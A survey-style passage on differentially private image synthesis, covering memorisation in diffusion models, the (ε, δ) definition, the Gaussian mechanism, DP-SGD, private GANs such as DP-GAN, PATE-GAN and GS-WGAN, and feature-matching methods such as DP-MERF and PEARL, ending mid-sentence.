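# Differentially private image synthesis classified by where the noise is added: input, model and output levels

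## Differential privacy, image generators and the points where noise can enter

Differentially private image synthesis produces artificial images that resemble a sensitive collection, such as a hospital's scans or a set of faces, under a mathematical limit on what anyone can learn about a single image in it. The collection is called the *sensitive dataset*, and the generative model that produces the artificial images is called the *synthesiser*. A hospital that is not allowed to share its X-rays with outside researchers could give them synthetic X-rays to train a classifier on. The limit comes from differential privacy, a definition that a useful procedure can meet only by adding random noise, and methods differ in where they add it.

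Differential privacy is fairly mature, but its use for images is much newer. The US standards agency NIST notes that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have deployed differential privacy, though a lack of standards still makes vendors' claims hard to judge.

### Why synthetic images are not private by themselves

Image generators can memorise their training images and reproduce them, so an artificial image can expose a real person. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, describes the belief that artificial images expose nobody because they show no real person as a "common and dangerous misconception".

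The best-known demonstration comes from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*. They took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images of Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, and generated 500 pictures from each caption. Different random seeds normally give different pictures, so they suspected a memorised image when ten or more of the 500 were nearly identical. They confirmed only 109 near-copies among 175 million generated pictures, and most of the copied images had occurred at least 100 times in the training data. However, images can be memorised without being duplicated, as the team also recovered three images that occurred only once in the training data of Imagen, a larger model that Google had not released. They then drew about a million samples from 16 small models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny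 photographs, and found copies of 1,280 different training images, or 2.5% of the dataset.

The problem looks worse in medical collections, which are smaller. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) trained generators on knee and brain MRI, coronary CT and X-ray images, using between 242 and 10,000 training examples. They generated as many synthetic examples as there were real ones. On average, they detected 37.2% of the patient data as memorised and classed 68.7% of the synthetic examples as copies. These figures depend on the cut-off for a copy, which the team set at a similarity that only 5% of training images reach with their nearest neighbour among real scans held out of training. In the X-ray experiment, the held-out set was as large as the synthetic one, so chance resemblance would account for roughly 5%, but they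 found 32.6%. Some of the "copies" of knee scans lacked fine detail, but a hospital could still hardly publish such a collection.

*On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. A sufficiently powerful and perfectly optimised diffusion model will only ever output its training images, because this minimises the training loss. Real models often don't behave this way, and that needs explaining. Attacks also continue to work. In *MGE*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted hundreds of images from pretrained diffusion models by steering generation with a classifier that estimates whether an image was in the training set.

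A data holder who searches the output for copies and deletes them prevents only that kind of leak. An attacker may just want to learn whether a particular image was in the training set, an attack called *membership inference*. If the dataset consists of patients with one disease, the answer reveals a diagnosis. With full access to models trained on CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues correctly identified over 70% of training images while mistaking 1% of other images for training images. The data holder therefore needs a guarantee about the procedure that made the images, one that holds whatever the attacker tries.

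### The definition

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe differential privacy as a promise to each person in a dataset that allowing the use of their data will not affect them. Their example is a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise as a result, but it would have risen even if the smoker had not taken part. On this view, the study has not breached the smoker's privacy, because the harm came from a fact about people in general. Similarly, an image synthesiser may show what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, but should show almost nothing that depends on one patient's X-ray.

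Formally, let M be a randomised procedure; here, M is everything that happens between the sensitive dataset and the release. Call two datasets *neighbouring* if they differ in one image. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Ignoring δ, ε = 0.5 means that the presence of one image can make any outcome at most 1.65 times as likely, so an observer learns little from the outcome about whether the image was there. With ε = 10, the permitted factor is about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues count values of ε below ten as reasonable and values below one as strong. At ten, the inequality alone guarantees little, so accepting such a budget relies partly on the assumption that real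 attackers are weaker than the attacker in the definition, who may know every other image in the dataset and have unlimited computing power.

The term δ allows a probability that the bound fails, and it must be very small. A procedure that publishes each real image, unaltered, with probability δ satisfies the definition with ε = 0, yet if δ is 1/N for a dataset of N images, it publishes one of them on average. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore set δ to 1/(N log N) in *DPImageBench*, a benchmark of twelve image-synthesis methods, and point out that many earlier papers used 0.00001 regardless of dataset size.

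"Differ in one image" can mean two things. Under *add-or-remove-one*, one dataset contains an image that the other lacks. Under *replace-one*, the datasets have the same size, but one image in the first is replaced by another in the second. Both conventions appear in the image literature. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so by the simplest conversion, a procedure with budget ε under add-or-remove-one has a budget of about 2ε under replace-one. For this reason, Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz (2023) warn in *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* that equal values of ε do not necessarily mean equal protection.

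Both conventions also protect a single image, not all the images of one person. A patient with ten scans in the collection has a weaker guarantee than a patient with one, because removing the first patient changes ten entries. A data holder can treat all of a person's images as a single unit, but must group the data that way from the start, which leaves fewer units.

### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

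Dwork and Roth stress that differential privacy is a definition and not an algorithm. The algorithm that nearly all image synthesis relies on is the *Gaussian mechanism*: compute a quantity from the data, then add normally distributed noise to it. How much noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the quantity, the most that one image can change it. For a function f that returns a vector, the sensitivity is

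Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖,

where the maximum runs over all neighbouring datasets and the bars denote ordinary Euclidean length. The mechanism releases

f(D) + N(0, σ²Δ²I),

which means independent noise with standard deviation σΔ in every coordinate. The number σ is the *noise multiplier*. It says how large the noise is relative to the largest possible contribution of one image.

The classical rule for choosing it is

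σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the noise multiplier is √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε = √(2 ln 125,000)/0.5 ≈ 4.84/0.5 ≈ 9.7.

Whether a standard deviation of 9.7Δ is large depends on Δ. Suppose a data holder describes each of 10,000 images by a vector of length at most one and wants to release the average vector. Replacing one image moves the average by at most 2/10,000, so Δ is 0.0002 and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.0019. If the vector has 10,000 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about 0.19, while the average has a length of at most one. Averaging over more images shrinks the noise and describing the images with more numbers increases it, a trade-off that recurs in every method of private image synthesis.

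The classical rule is neither tight nor general. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, point out that its proof covers only ε below one and that it asks for more noise than necessary. They derived an exact condition. With Φ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if

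Φ(1/(2σ) − εσ) − e^ε · Φ(−1/(2σ) − εσ) ≤ δ.

σ has no closed-form solution, but a computer can find it numerically almost instantly. For the same ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 7.0, which cuts the variance of the noise nearly in half without weakening the privacy guarantee. Many image-synthesis papers report results at ε between 1 and 10, where the classical rule is unproven, so σ must be calculated numerically there.

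### Post-processing and composition

Two rules make it possible to build large procedures out of such pieces.

Under the *post-processing* property, anything computed from a differentially private result, without going back to the data, has the same privacy guarantee. If the training of a synthesiser satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, its owner can generate a million images, publish them and let others train classifiers on them without increasing ε or δ.

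*Composition* governs procedures that consult the data repeatedly. In the simplest version the budgets add up: ten releases at (0.5, 0.00001) cost at most (5, 0.0001) together. This is valid but wasteful, and researchers usually track the loss with Rényi differential privacy instead. It measures how far apart the output distributions on neighbouring datasets lie, using a divergence with an adjustable order α > 1. For the Gaussian mechanism this loss is α/(2σ²), and the losses of successive steps simply add. At the end, a formula that Chen and colleagues give converts the total ρ back into

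ε = ρ + ln((α − 1)/α) − (ln δ + ln α)/(α − 1),

and one picks the α that makes ε smallest. Ten releases with σ = 9.7 have a total loss of 10α/(2σ²). At α = 14 that converts to ε of about 1.35 with δ still at 0.00001, where plain addition gave 5.

### DP-SGD: training a network with noise

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the trainer picks a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of the network's weights would reduce the error on the batch. The trainer then moves the weights a little that way. Any image in the batch can influence the weights, and nothing bounds how much. Abadi and colleagues solved this in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) with a modified procedure, DP-SGD, which applies the Gaussian mechanism at every step:

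1. Draw a random batch and compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each image in it.
2. Clip each gradient to a fixed norm C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to the sum.
4. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights with the result.

With θ for the weights and η for the learning rate, the update is

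θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · ( Σᵢ clip(gᵢ, C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ).

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one image changes the sum by at most C, so the noise can be scaled to hide that change. C is therefore the sensitivity, and σ is again the noise multiplier. The noise is also divided by B, so its standard deviation in the average gradient is σC/B, and doubling the batch halves it. This is why private training benefits from large batches, although they also use each image more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee.

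A training run may take tens of thousands of steps, so the bound on total privacy loss depends heavily on how the losses from each step are added up. Each step uses only a random sample of the images, which lowers the privacy loss per step because any given image was probably not in the sample. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* gives the example of a run in which each batch holds 1% of the data, σ is 4 and δ is 0.00001. After 400 passes over the data, or 40,000 steps, the best general composition theorem of the time gave ε = 24.22. The paper's own accounting method, a forerunner of the Rényi approach, gave ε = 2.55 for the same run.

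DP-SGD has other drawbacks. It needs a separate gradient for each training example, which takes more time and memory than the single batch gradient that standard software computes. Clipping these gradients also distorts the direction of their average. Finally, DP-SGD adds noise to the update of every trained weight, and an image generator may have many millions of them.

### Three kinds of generator

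A *generative adversarial network* (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator G turns a vector z of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator D takes an image and returns a score for how real it looks. Training alternates between them. One kind of step changes the discriminator's weights so that real images score higher and generated ones lower; the other changes the generator's weights so that its images score higher. In the usual notation, the two pursue opposite ends of one objective,

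min over G, max over D, of E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real image. Afterwards the developer discards the discriminator and keeps the generator. Only the discriminator ever takes a real image as input. Information about the real images reaches the generator through gradients that pass back from the discriminator, and a designer can put noise at several places along that path.

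A *diffusion model* is a network that removes noise from images. (This noise is part of how the model works and has nothing to do with privacy.) During training, the developer takes a real image x₀, picks a random step t, and mixes the image with Gaussian noise e to get

xₜ = √āₜ · x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) · e,

where āₜ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as t grows, so that late steps are almost pure noise. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts e, and training minimises the squared error of the prediction. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. *Latent* diffusion models, including Stable Diffusion, do the same with a compressed version of the image, which is cheaper. Here real images go straight into the network that will later do the generating, with no discriminator in between, and Chen and colleagues conclude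 that this leaves less choice about where to put the privacy noise.

A *foundation model API* is an interface to a large generator that a company or research group has already trained on other data. It may be a web service, such as OpenAI's DALL-E, or a software library that runs Stable Diffusion on the user's own machine. The two operations relevant here return random images, often for a text prompt, and variations of an image that the user supplies. Web services generally give no access to gradients, which rules out DP-SGD, and uploading sensitive images to another company may itself breach privacy. Lin and colleagues argue in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (2023) that the generator's wide range already includes images close to the private ones, though random calls will rarely produce them, so the user needs a private way to guide generation towards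 the sensitive data.

### How to tell whether the images are any good

Researchers mostly report two numbers. The *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), measures how far generated images are from real ones. One passes both sets through Inception, an image-recognition network, and records the features it computes. One then fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features. If the means are m and m′ and the covariance matrices are K and K′,

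FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(K + K′ − 2(KK′)^½).

A lower FID is better, and two sets with the same mean and covariance score zero. FID does not detect copying, so a synthesiser that returned the sensitive dataset itself would also score zero. In a generator trained without privacy protection, a good score may even be a bad sign. As Nasr and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to better FID, the share of training images they could identify at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

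*Downstream accuracy* is closer to what a user wants. It measures how often a classifier trained only on the synthetic images is right on real test images. Researchers often train a classifier for many rounds and report the round that did best on the sensitive test images. Gong and colleagues object that this inflates the reported accuracy and uses private data outside the privacy budget. At ε = 1, choosing the classifier with synthetic images instead lowered accuracy by 4.48% on average over seven datasets, and choosing it by a noisy score on separate real images lowered it by 1.33%. The two measures can also disagree, since images can look right but lack what a classifier needs to tell the classes apart.

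### From sensitive images to released images

The pipeline often begins with *pretraining*, in which the developer trains the synthesiser on public images; this costs no privacy budget. The sensitive images come in next, either directly or as a summary of their features, and the developer uses them to train the synthesiser or to steer one that already exists. The synthesiser then generates images, and the data holder releases them. Somewhere along this route the noise goes in, and by the post-processing rule everything computed from the noisy result alone falls under the guarantee. Chen and colleagues call this boundary the *privacy barrier*. Gong and colleagues distinguish three places for the noise:

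- At the *input level*, the developer adds noise to a summary or to features of the sensitive images before training the synthesiser on them.
- At the *model level*, the developer adds noise to the gradients or to the loss while the synthesiser trains.
- At the *output level*, the developer adds noise during synthesis, to the votes by which the sensitive images select among generated ones.

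## Noise in the training of adversarial networks, 2017 to 2021

The first deep generative models with a differential privacy guarantee were GANs, with noise added during training. Only the discriminator takes real data as input, so designers could add the noise either to its updates, which they tried first, or to the signal it sends to the generator.

### Training the discriminator with DP-SGD

The approach goes back to a medical preprint by Beaulieu-Jones, Wu and colleagues (2017), *Privacy-preserving generative deep neural networks support clinical data sharing*. They wanted to let researchers explore clinical trial data without signing a data use agreement. In the journal version, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2019) trained a GAN on 6,000 participants of a blood-pressure trial. Each participant was represented by 36 numbers, made up of two blood-pressure readings and a medication count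 from each of 12 visits. They used DP-SGD for the discriminator only. Training used ε = 3.5 of the privacy budget, and choosing which saved versions of the generator to use took another 0.5, which many later papers leave out. Three clinicians rated the realism of the records, giving real ones an average of 5.26 out of 10 and synthetic ones 5.18.

Thirty-six numbers are very few compared with an image. Even the small handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set of 60,000 training images, have 784 pixels each. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, took the idea to MNIST under the name DP-GAN. In the form that later researchers use, with φ for the discriminator's weights, θ for the generator's, and L_D and L_G for their losses, one round of training is

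φ ← φ − η_D · (1/B) · ( Σᵢ clip(∇_φ L_D(xᵢ), C) + N(0, σ²C²I) )

θ ← θ − η_G · ∇_θ L_G.

The first line applies DP-SGD to the discriminator. The second line adds no noise because the generator's gradient depends on random inputs and on φ, which is already private. The generator is therefore private by post-processing.

Xie and colleagues' own version differs in one respect. They used a Wasserstein GAN, in which the discriminator gives each image a score and learns to maximise

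E[D(x)] − E[D(G(z))],

the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. This works only if the score cannot change too sharply from one image to a similar one, so after each step the trainer forces every weight of the discriminator back into a narrow range, here −0.01 to 0.01. Xie and colleagues proved that limiting the weights also limits each image's gradient, and they scaled the noise to that limit instead of clipping the gradients.

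Their privacy accounting has a gap, however. They set the noise by

σ = 2q · √(n ln(1/δ)) / ε,

where q is the share of the data in a batch and n is the number of discriminator steps between two generator updates. The formula therefore covers five discriminator steps, while the MNIST run had 500,000 generator updates. With their settings it asks for σ of only about 0.016 at ε = 1, far too little to hide an image whose gradient is as long as the proof allows. If the ε values in their experiments, from 0.72 to 11.5, come from this formula, they show which runs had more noise but don't bound the privacy loss of a whole run. The experiments do show what noise does to the pictures: as it grew, the digits became blurrier and the training fluctuated more.

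### PATE-GAN: noisy votes instead of noisy gradients

PATE-GAN, which appeared in 2019, protects the discriminator in a different way. It builds on PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), a method for training classifiers in which many "teacher" models vote on the labels from which a "student" model learns. PATE requires a set of public images for the teachers to label. PATE-GAN has them label the generator's images instead. The trainer proceeds as follows:

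1. Divide the sensitive dataset into parts that do not overlap. The original paper used one part for every 1,000 records.
2. Train one teacher discriminator on each part, without noise, to tell its real images from generated ones.
3. Generate new images and have every teacher vote "real" or "fake" on each of them.
4. Add random noise to the two vote counts and take the larger noisy count as the label.
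5. Train a student discriminator on the generated images and their noisy labels.
6. Update the generator against the student, then go back to step 2.

Each real image is used to train only one teacher, so changing it alters at most one vote. If 50 of 60 teachers vote "fake", the noise easily hides that change and rarely reverses the result. The student is trained only on generated images and noisy labels, and the generator learns only from the student, so the privacy guarantee extends to both by post-processing. The student is necessary because, as *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (2019) points out, a noisy vote is not differentiable and so gives the generator no gradient.

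When nearly all teachers vote the same way, the accounting assigns that vote a much smaller privacy loss than the worst case. But the resulting ε depends on the sensitive data, so publishing it also leaks a little information. Chen and colleagues note in their 2023 overview that a fair comparison with other methods therefore requires additional noise.

The student's restricted view is a weakness with images. When Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, tried to extend PATE-GAN to image datasets, all the teachers soon classified every generated image as fake, which left the student with nothing to learn from and the generator with no gradient. They changed the initial weights, network sizes and number of updates, but training always got stuck within 1,000 iterations. Another team got PATE-GAN to work to some extent on MNIST. Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023), in *Private GANs, Revisited*,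 cite its downstream accuracy of about 67% at ε = 10. Most users of PATE-GAN applied it to tabular data rather than images.

### The audit of PATE-GAN

Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, tested six public implementations of PATE-GAN, three of them by some of its original authors. They first tried to reproduce the original AUROC scores on four tabular datasets at ε = 1. AUROC measures classifier performance, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. On average, the implementations' margins above 0.5 were between 25% and 77% smaller than the published ones. On one credit dataset, the original paper reported 0.87, but four of the six implementations scored between 0.50 and 0.52.

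They then measured the privacy loss by attacking the programs. In such an audit, one trains the generator many times, sometimes with a chosen record in the dataset and sometimes without it, and an attacker guesses which from the output. Suppose the attacker's false-positive rate is at most a and the false-negative rate is at most b. Then the true ε must be at least the larger of

ln((1 − a − δ)/b) and ln((1 − b − δ)/a).

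If an attacker's false positive and false negative rates are both 5%, ε must be at least 2.9, so a claim of ε = 1 would be false. All six implementations leaked more information than their stated ε allowed.

Ganev and colleagues traced this to 19 privacy violations in the code. Two of the programs, including the original authors' first release, had no teachers. They trained a single discriminator on all the data and did not track the privacy budget. Other programs divided the data among the teachers incorrectly or added up the privacy loss incorrectly. Five of the six also did not protect the minimum and maximum of each column, which can reveal an unusual record.

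These errors are in the code, so the argument that the algorithm is private still stands. The algorithm's published accuracy is more doubtful, because the code first released with the paper did not run the algorithm the paper describes. The audit also shows that a stated ε is weak evidence of privacy until someone has checked the code.

### GS-WGAN: noise on the way to the generator

DP-GAN and PATE-GAN both protect a discriminator that the developer will throw away after training. The 2020 method of Chen and colleagues, GS-WGAN, leaves it unprotected and adds noise only to what the generator receives from it. By the chain rule, the generator's gradient for one generated image is a product of two factors:

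∇_θ L_G = ∇_{G(z)} L_G · J_θ G(z).

The factor ∇_{G(z)} L_G comes from the discriminator and describes how each pixel of the generated image should change for the image to look more real. The factor J_θ G(z) describes how the pixels depend on the generator's weights. The trainer can compute it without looking at any real data, so only the discriminator's factor needs protection:

g̃ = ( clip(∇_{G(z)} L_G, C) + N(0, σ²C²I) ) · J_θ G(z).

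The discriminator can now be as large as the developer likes and train on the real images without clipping or noise. The team trained the discriminators for 2,000 iterations against temporary generators, which they discarded before creating the private generator. This used no privacy budget. However, nobody may release the discriminator, because it has no privacy protection and may have memorised real images.

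The noise is also added to fewer values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, while the discriminator in Bie, Kamath and Zhang's later experiments had 1.72 million weights. Even so, with the default σ of 1.07 and C = 1, the noise vector for one image has a length of about 30, while the clipped gradient has a length of at most 1. The generator can therefore learn only by averaging over many images and steps.

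GS-WGAN also makes the clipping bound C easier to choose. With a standard GAN loss, gradient lengths in the paper's experiments were about 12 ± 10, so any usual bound cuts most gradients severely, and finding a good one takes many trial runs. GS-WGAN instead uses a Wasserstein loss with a penalty that pushes the length of the discriminator's gradient towards one, so setting C = 1 removes little information and needs no search.

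The design also suits data held separately by many parties. For example, each hospital could train its own discriminator and share only noisy pixel gradients. The team tested this arrangement on handwriting from hundreds of users, but ε was about 599, which provides practically no privacy guarantee.

### What one update costs

Each update of GS-WGAN uses up far more privacy than an update of DP-GAN, for two reasons.

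In a DP-GAN discriminator update, the trainer adds noise once, to the sum of the clipped gradients, so the update counts as one use of the Gaussian mechanism, with sensitivity equal to the clipping bound C, whatever the batch size. In GS-WGAN, a real image used to train the discriminator can influence the gradient for every generated image in a batch. A generator update on 32 generated images therefore releases 32 noisy gradients that may depend on the same real image, and it counts as 32 uses of the mechanism.

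The sensitivity is also higher. Nobody knows how far one real image has shifted the discriminator. In the worst case its removal turns a gradient of length C to point the opposite way, so the sensitivity is 2C. (This holds for both add-or-remove-one and replace-one, whereas DP-SGD has sensitivity C under the former and 2C under the latter.)

With noise of standard deviation σC, the Rényi loss at order α is

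- α/(2σ²) for a DP-GAN discriminator update;
- 32 · 2α/σ² = 64α/σ² for a GS-WGAN update on 32 images.

At equal σ, a GS-WGAN update incurs 128 times the privacy loss of a DP-GAN update. A factor of 32 comes from the number of images and a factor of four from the doubled sensitivity. This comparison leaves out subsampling, which makes the privacy loss of DP-GAN much smaller, as it does for all DP-SGD training. In GS-WGAN, drawing a fresh random batch at each step does not by itself reduce the privacy loss, because the discriminator still depends on all earlier batches.

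In 2020, Chen and colleagues divided the data into 1,000 subsets, trained a separate discriminator on each, and had the generator consult one at random at each step. A given real image can then influence a step only if the generator draws the discriminator for that image's subset, which has a probability of 1/1,000. How much this reduces the privacy loss depends on how much one step reveals. By the paper's formulas, with σ = 1.07 and order α = 2, the loss for a step with a single generated image falls from 3.5 to about 0.00007. For a step in which 32 images all go to the same discriminator, it falls only from 112 to 99, because the 32 noisy gradients together reveal so much that a small chance of being involved gives little protection. If each of the 32 images went to a newly drawn discriminator, the loss for the step would be only about 0.002.

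The team reports results at ε = 10, with a default of 20,000 training steps, but does not state the batch size. By these formulas, a batch size of 32 would give an ε far above 10, so the reported ε needs checking against the code before anyone relies on it.

### Three variants

Several methods kept the noise between discriminator and generator but changed what passes through it.

*G-PATE* (2019) combines this placement of the noise with PATE. Teacher discriminators, each trained on a separate part of the data, connect directly to the generator, without a student discriminator. Each teacher computes a gradient for the generated image, and G-PATE sorts the gradient values into a few bins so that the teachers can vote on them. Voting on every pixel would use too much of the privacy budget, so G-PATE first projects the gradient onto a few random directions. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz used ten directions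 in their comparison, which discards most of the gradient.

*DataLens* (2021) describes a less wasteful way to compress gradients. Each teacher keeps only the k largest entries of its gradient and reduces each to a plus or minus sign. The trainer then sums the signs and adds noise. One real image can at most reverse all k signs of one teacher, so the sensitivity is 2√k. A larger k preserves more of the gradient's direction but requires more noise.

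*Don't Generate Me* (2021) introduced DP-Sinkhorn, which has no discriminator. It compares a batch of real images with a batch of generated ones using the Sinkhorn divergence, a fast approximation of the least effort needed to move one set of points onto the other. The trainer clips the resulting gradient at the generated images and adds noise, as in GS-WGAN. Because the divergence is a fixed formula, it retains nothing from earlier batches, and subsampling works as it does in ordinary DP-SGD. Training is also more stable without a discriminator. Unlike a discriminator, however, a fixed formula cannot learn which features of the images matter.

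### Why the training went wrong, and a simple repair

GANs are difficult to train even without noise. The generator learns from the discriminator's feedback, so it improves only while the discriminator can distinguish real images from generated ones. If the generator improves much faster than the discriminator, it may keep producing the same few images that the discriminator classifies as real, a failure known as *mode collapse*.

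DP-GAN disturbs this balance by adding noise to the discriminator's updates but not the generator's. In the basic setup of Bie and colleagues, with σ = 1 and 128 real and 128 generated images per batch, the noise vector is about 1,300C long, while the clipped gradients add up to at most 256C. On MNIST, they found that the discriminator was about 60% accurate without privacy. With noise, its accuracy fell to 50% at the very start of training and never recovered, so the generator was learning from a discriminator that did no better than chance.

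Their remedy was to let the discriminator take more steps between generator updates. This uses no extra privacy budget, because only discriminator steps use real images and their total number stays the same. At ε = 10, increasing the number of steps from one to 50 improved FID on MNIST from 205.3 to 18.5 and downstream accuracy from 40.3% to 93.0%. Taking many more than 50 steps made the results worse, because the budget ran out before the generator had been updated enough times.

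An alternative to extra discriminator steps is to keep one discriminator step per generator step and lower σ, which leaves fewer steps within the privacy budget. The best accuracy with this approach was 57.5%. Extra discriminator steps made results worse in a GAN trained without privacy, which supports the explanation that they compensate for the noise.

The imbalance wasted privacy budget in the runs with ten discriminator steps per generator step. These runs produced their best images after 50,000 discriminator steps, at ε of about 2.85. By 150,000 steps, many of the sixes and sevens were near-copies of one another, so further training had increased the privacy loss and made the images worse. Xie and colleagues reported no mode collapse in 2018, but they took five discriminator steps per generator step, as was usual for Wasserstein GANs, and did not discuss that choice.

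Bie and colleagues then used larger batches and increased the number of discriminator steps during training whenever the discriminator became too poor at recognising generated images. This check uses no real images, so it adds no privacy loss. Accuracy on MNIST rose to 95.1%, and it reached 81.3% at ε = 1.

PATE-GAN, GS-WGAN, G-PATE and DataLens were all presented as improvements on DP-GAN, but Bie and colleagues found that DP-GAN with a well-chosen number of discriminator steps beat the published scores of all four on MNIST and on a similar set of clothing pictures. The DP-GAN baseline in the GS-WGAN paper reached 63% on MNIST with code whose developers had used one discriminator step per generator step. Much of the apparent gain from moving the noise probably came from comparison with a badly tuned DP-GAN. Bie and colleagues' comparison isn't entirely even, since they took the other methods'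 scores from earlier papers and did not retune those methods. They also chose their settings by comparing many runs on the sensitive data, while the stated ε covers a single run.

Even with rebalancing, DP-GAN performed poorly on harder images. On 32 × 32 pixel faces at ε = 10, the rebalanced version had an FID of 170.8, compared with 30.0 for the GAN trained without privacy.

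## Noise in features extracted from the images, 2021 to 2023

The GAN methods use the sensitive images throughout training, so the privacy budget limits how long training can last. Alternatively, the data holder can use the images once to compute a summary, add noise to it, and then train a generator until its images have nearly the same summary. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, this training uses no more of the privacy budget, so it can run for any length of time with a generator of any size.

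### DP-MERF: matching a noisy average

Harder, Adamczewski and Park (2020), in *DP-MERF*, set the pattern for these methods. They start from a *kernel*, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two images are. Theirs is the Gaussian kernel, which equals one for identical images and falls towards zero as their pixels move apart. A kernel gives a distance between two collections of images, the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

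MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are real images and y and y′ are generated ones. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are the same. A developer could train a generator to minimise it directly, but the last term compares real images with newly generated ones at every step, and each comparison would use up privacy budget.

DP-MERF separates the real images from the generated ones by replacing the kernel with a list of D features. The trainer draws D/2 random vectors ω from a normal distribution and computes, for each image,

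φ(x) = √(2/D) · (cos(ω₁·x), sin(ω₁·x), …, cos(ω_{D/2}·x), sin(ω_{D/2}·x)).

These are *random Fourier features*. Each pair of numbers records where the image falls along a wave with a random direction and frequency. With enough of them, the inner product φ(x)·φ(y) comes close to k(x, y), and the MMD becomes the distance between two average feature vectors. Such an average is a *mean embedding*. The whole method has four steps:

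1. Draw the random frequencies, which does not involve the data.
2. Compute the mean embedding of the m real images, μ = (1/m) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ).
3. Add Gaussian noise to it once: μ̃ = μ + N(0, σ²(2/m)²I).
4. Train the generator G to minimise ‖μ̃ − (1/n) Σⱼ φ(G(zⱼ))‖², with n freshly generated images at each step.

The factor 2/m in the third step is the sensitivity. Since cos² + sin² = 1, each of the D/2 pairs contributes 2/D to the squared length of φ(x), so every feature vector has length exactly one. If two datasets differ in that one contains x where the other contains x′, the other m − 1 terms of the average cancel, and

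‖μ(D) − μ(D′)‖ = (1/m) · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ (1/m) · (‖φ(x)‖ + ‖φ(x′)‖) = 2/m.

DP-MERF uses the replace-one convention, which treats the number of images as public. It needs no clipping, so there is no clipping bound to tune.

To produce labelled images, the trainer computes a separate sum for each class and divides each sum by m. One image still changes the result by at most 2/m. If some classes are much rarer than others, the trainer also releases a noisy count of each class, which uses part of the privacy budget, and rescales the sums.

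### Why the noise is not the main problem

With 55,000 images, 10,000 features and the earlier noise multiplier of 9.7 for ε = 0.5, the noise vector has a standard deviation of about 0.00035 in each coordinate and a length of about 0.035. The mean embedding has a length of at most one, and is shorter when the images vary a lot because their feature vectors partly cancel.

Labels make the signal-to-noise ratio worse. With ten classes of equal size there are 100,000 noisy numbers, and the noise has a length of about 0.11. Each class contributes a vector of length at most 0.1, so all ten together have a length of at most 0.32, which is still a usable signal.

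The noise does little harm in experiments. Harder, Adamczewski and Park trained twelve kinds of classifier on synthetic MNIST digits and averaged their accuracy on real ones. The average was 65.2% both at ε = 1 and without noise, and it fell only to 61.0% at ε = 0.2. The same classifiers reached 87.0% when trained on real digits, so most of the gap comes from the summary or the generator, and a larger privacy budget would not close it.

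Their error bound points the same way. The expected error in MMD² is at most about

4Dσ²/m² + 8σ√D/m + 8√(2π/D).

The first two terms come from the noise and the third from replacing the kernel with random features. In the unlabelled example, the noise terms total 0.14 and the third term is 0.20. Using more features reduces the third term but increases the other two. The bound is a worst case and probably far from the actual error, but it shows why a developer cannot just add features until the summary is good enough.

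DP-MERF still did well against the GANs of its time. In the same test, GS-WGAN reached 53% at ε = 10 and DP-GAN 48% at ε = 9.6. DP-MERF's digits looked noisier than those of GS-WGAN but were more useful for training. The averages are low partly because decision trees and similar classifiers overfitted the synthetic images, and a small neural network reached 80.7% at ε = 1. However, the DP-GAN tested predates the discovery that more discriminator steps greatly improve the method.

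### PEARL: choosing the frequencies

If the features are the bottleneck, better features should help. Liew, Takahashi and Ueno (2021), in *PEARL*, kept the Fourier features but changed which frequencies matter. They describe the images by the characteristic function

Φ(t) = E[exp(i t·x)]

at k random frequencies t. Its real and imaginary parts are the average cosine and sine, so this is the same kind of information that DP-MERF releases. Each value has a size of at most one, which gives a sensitivity of 2√k/m.

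PEARL adds two things. First, half the privacy budget goes to a noisy estimate of the average distance between images, which sets the range from which the trainer draws frequencies. Second, a *critic* gives more weight to the frequencies at which real and generated images differ most, while the generator tries to reduce the weighted difference:

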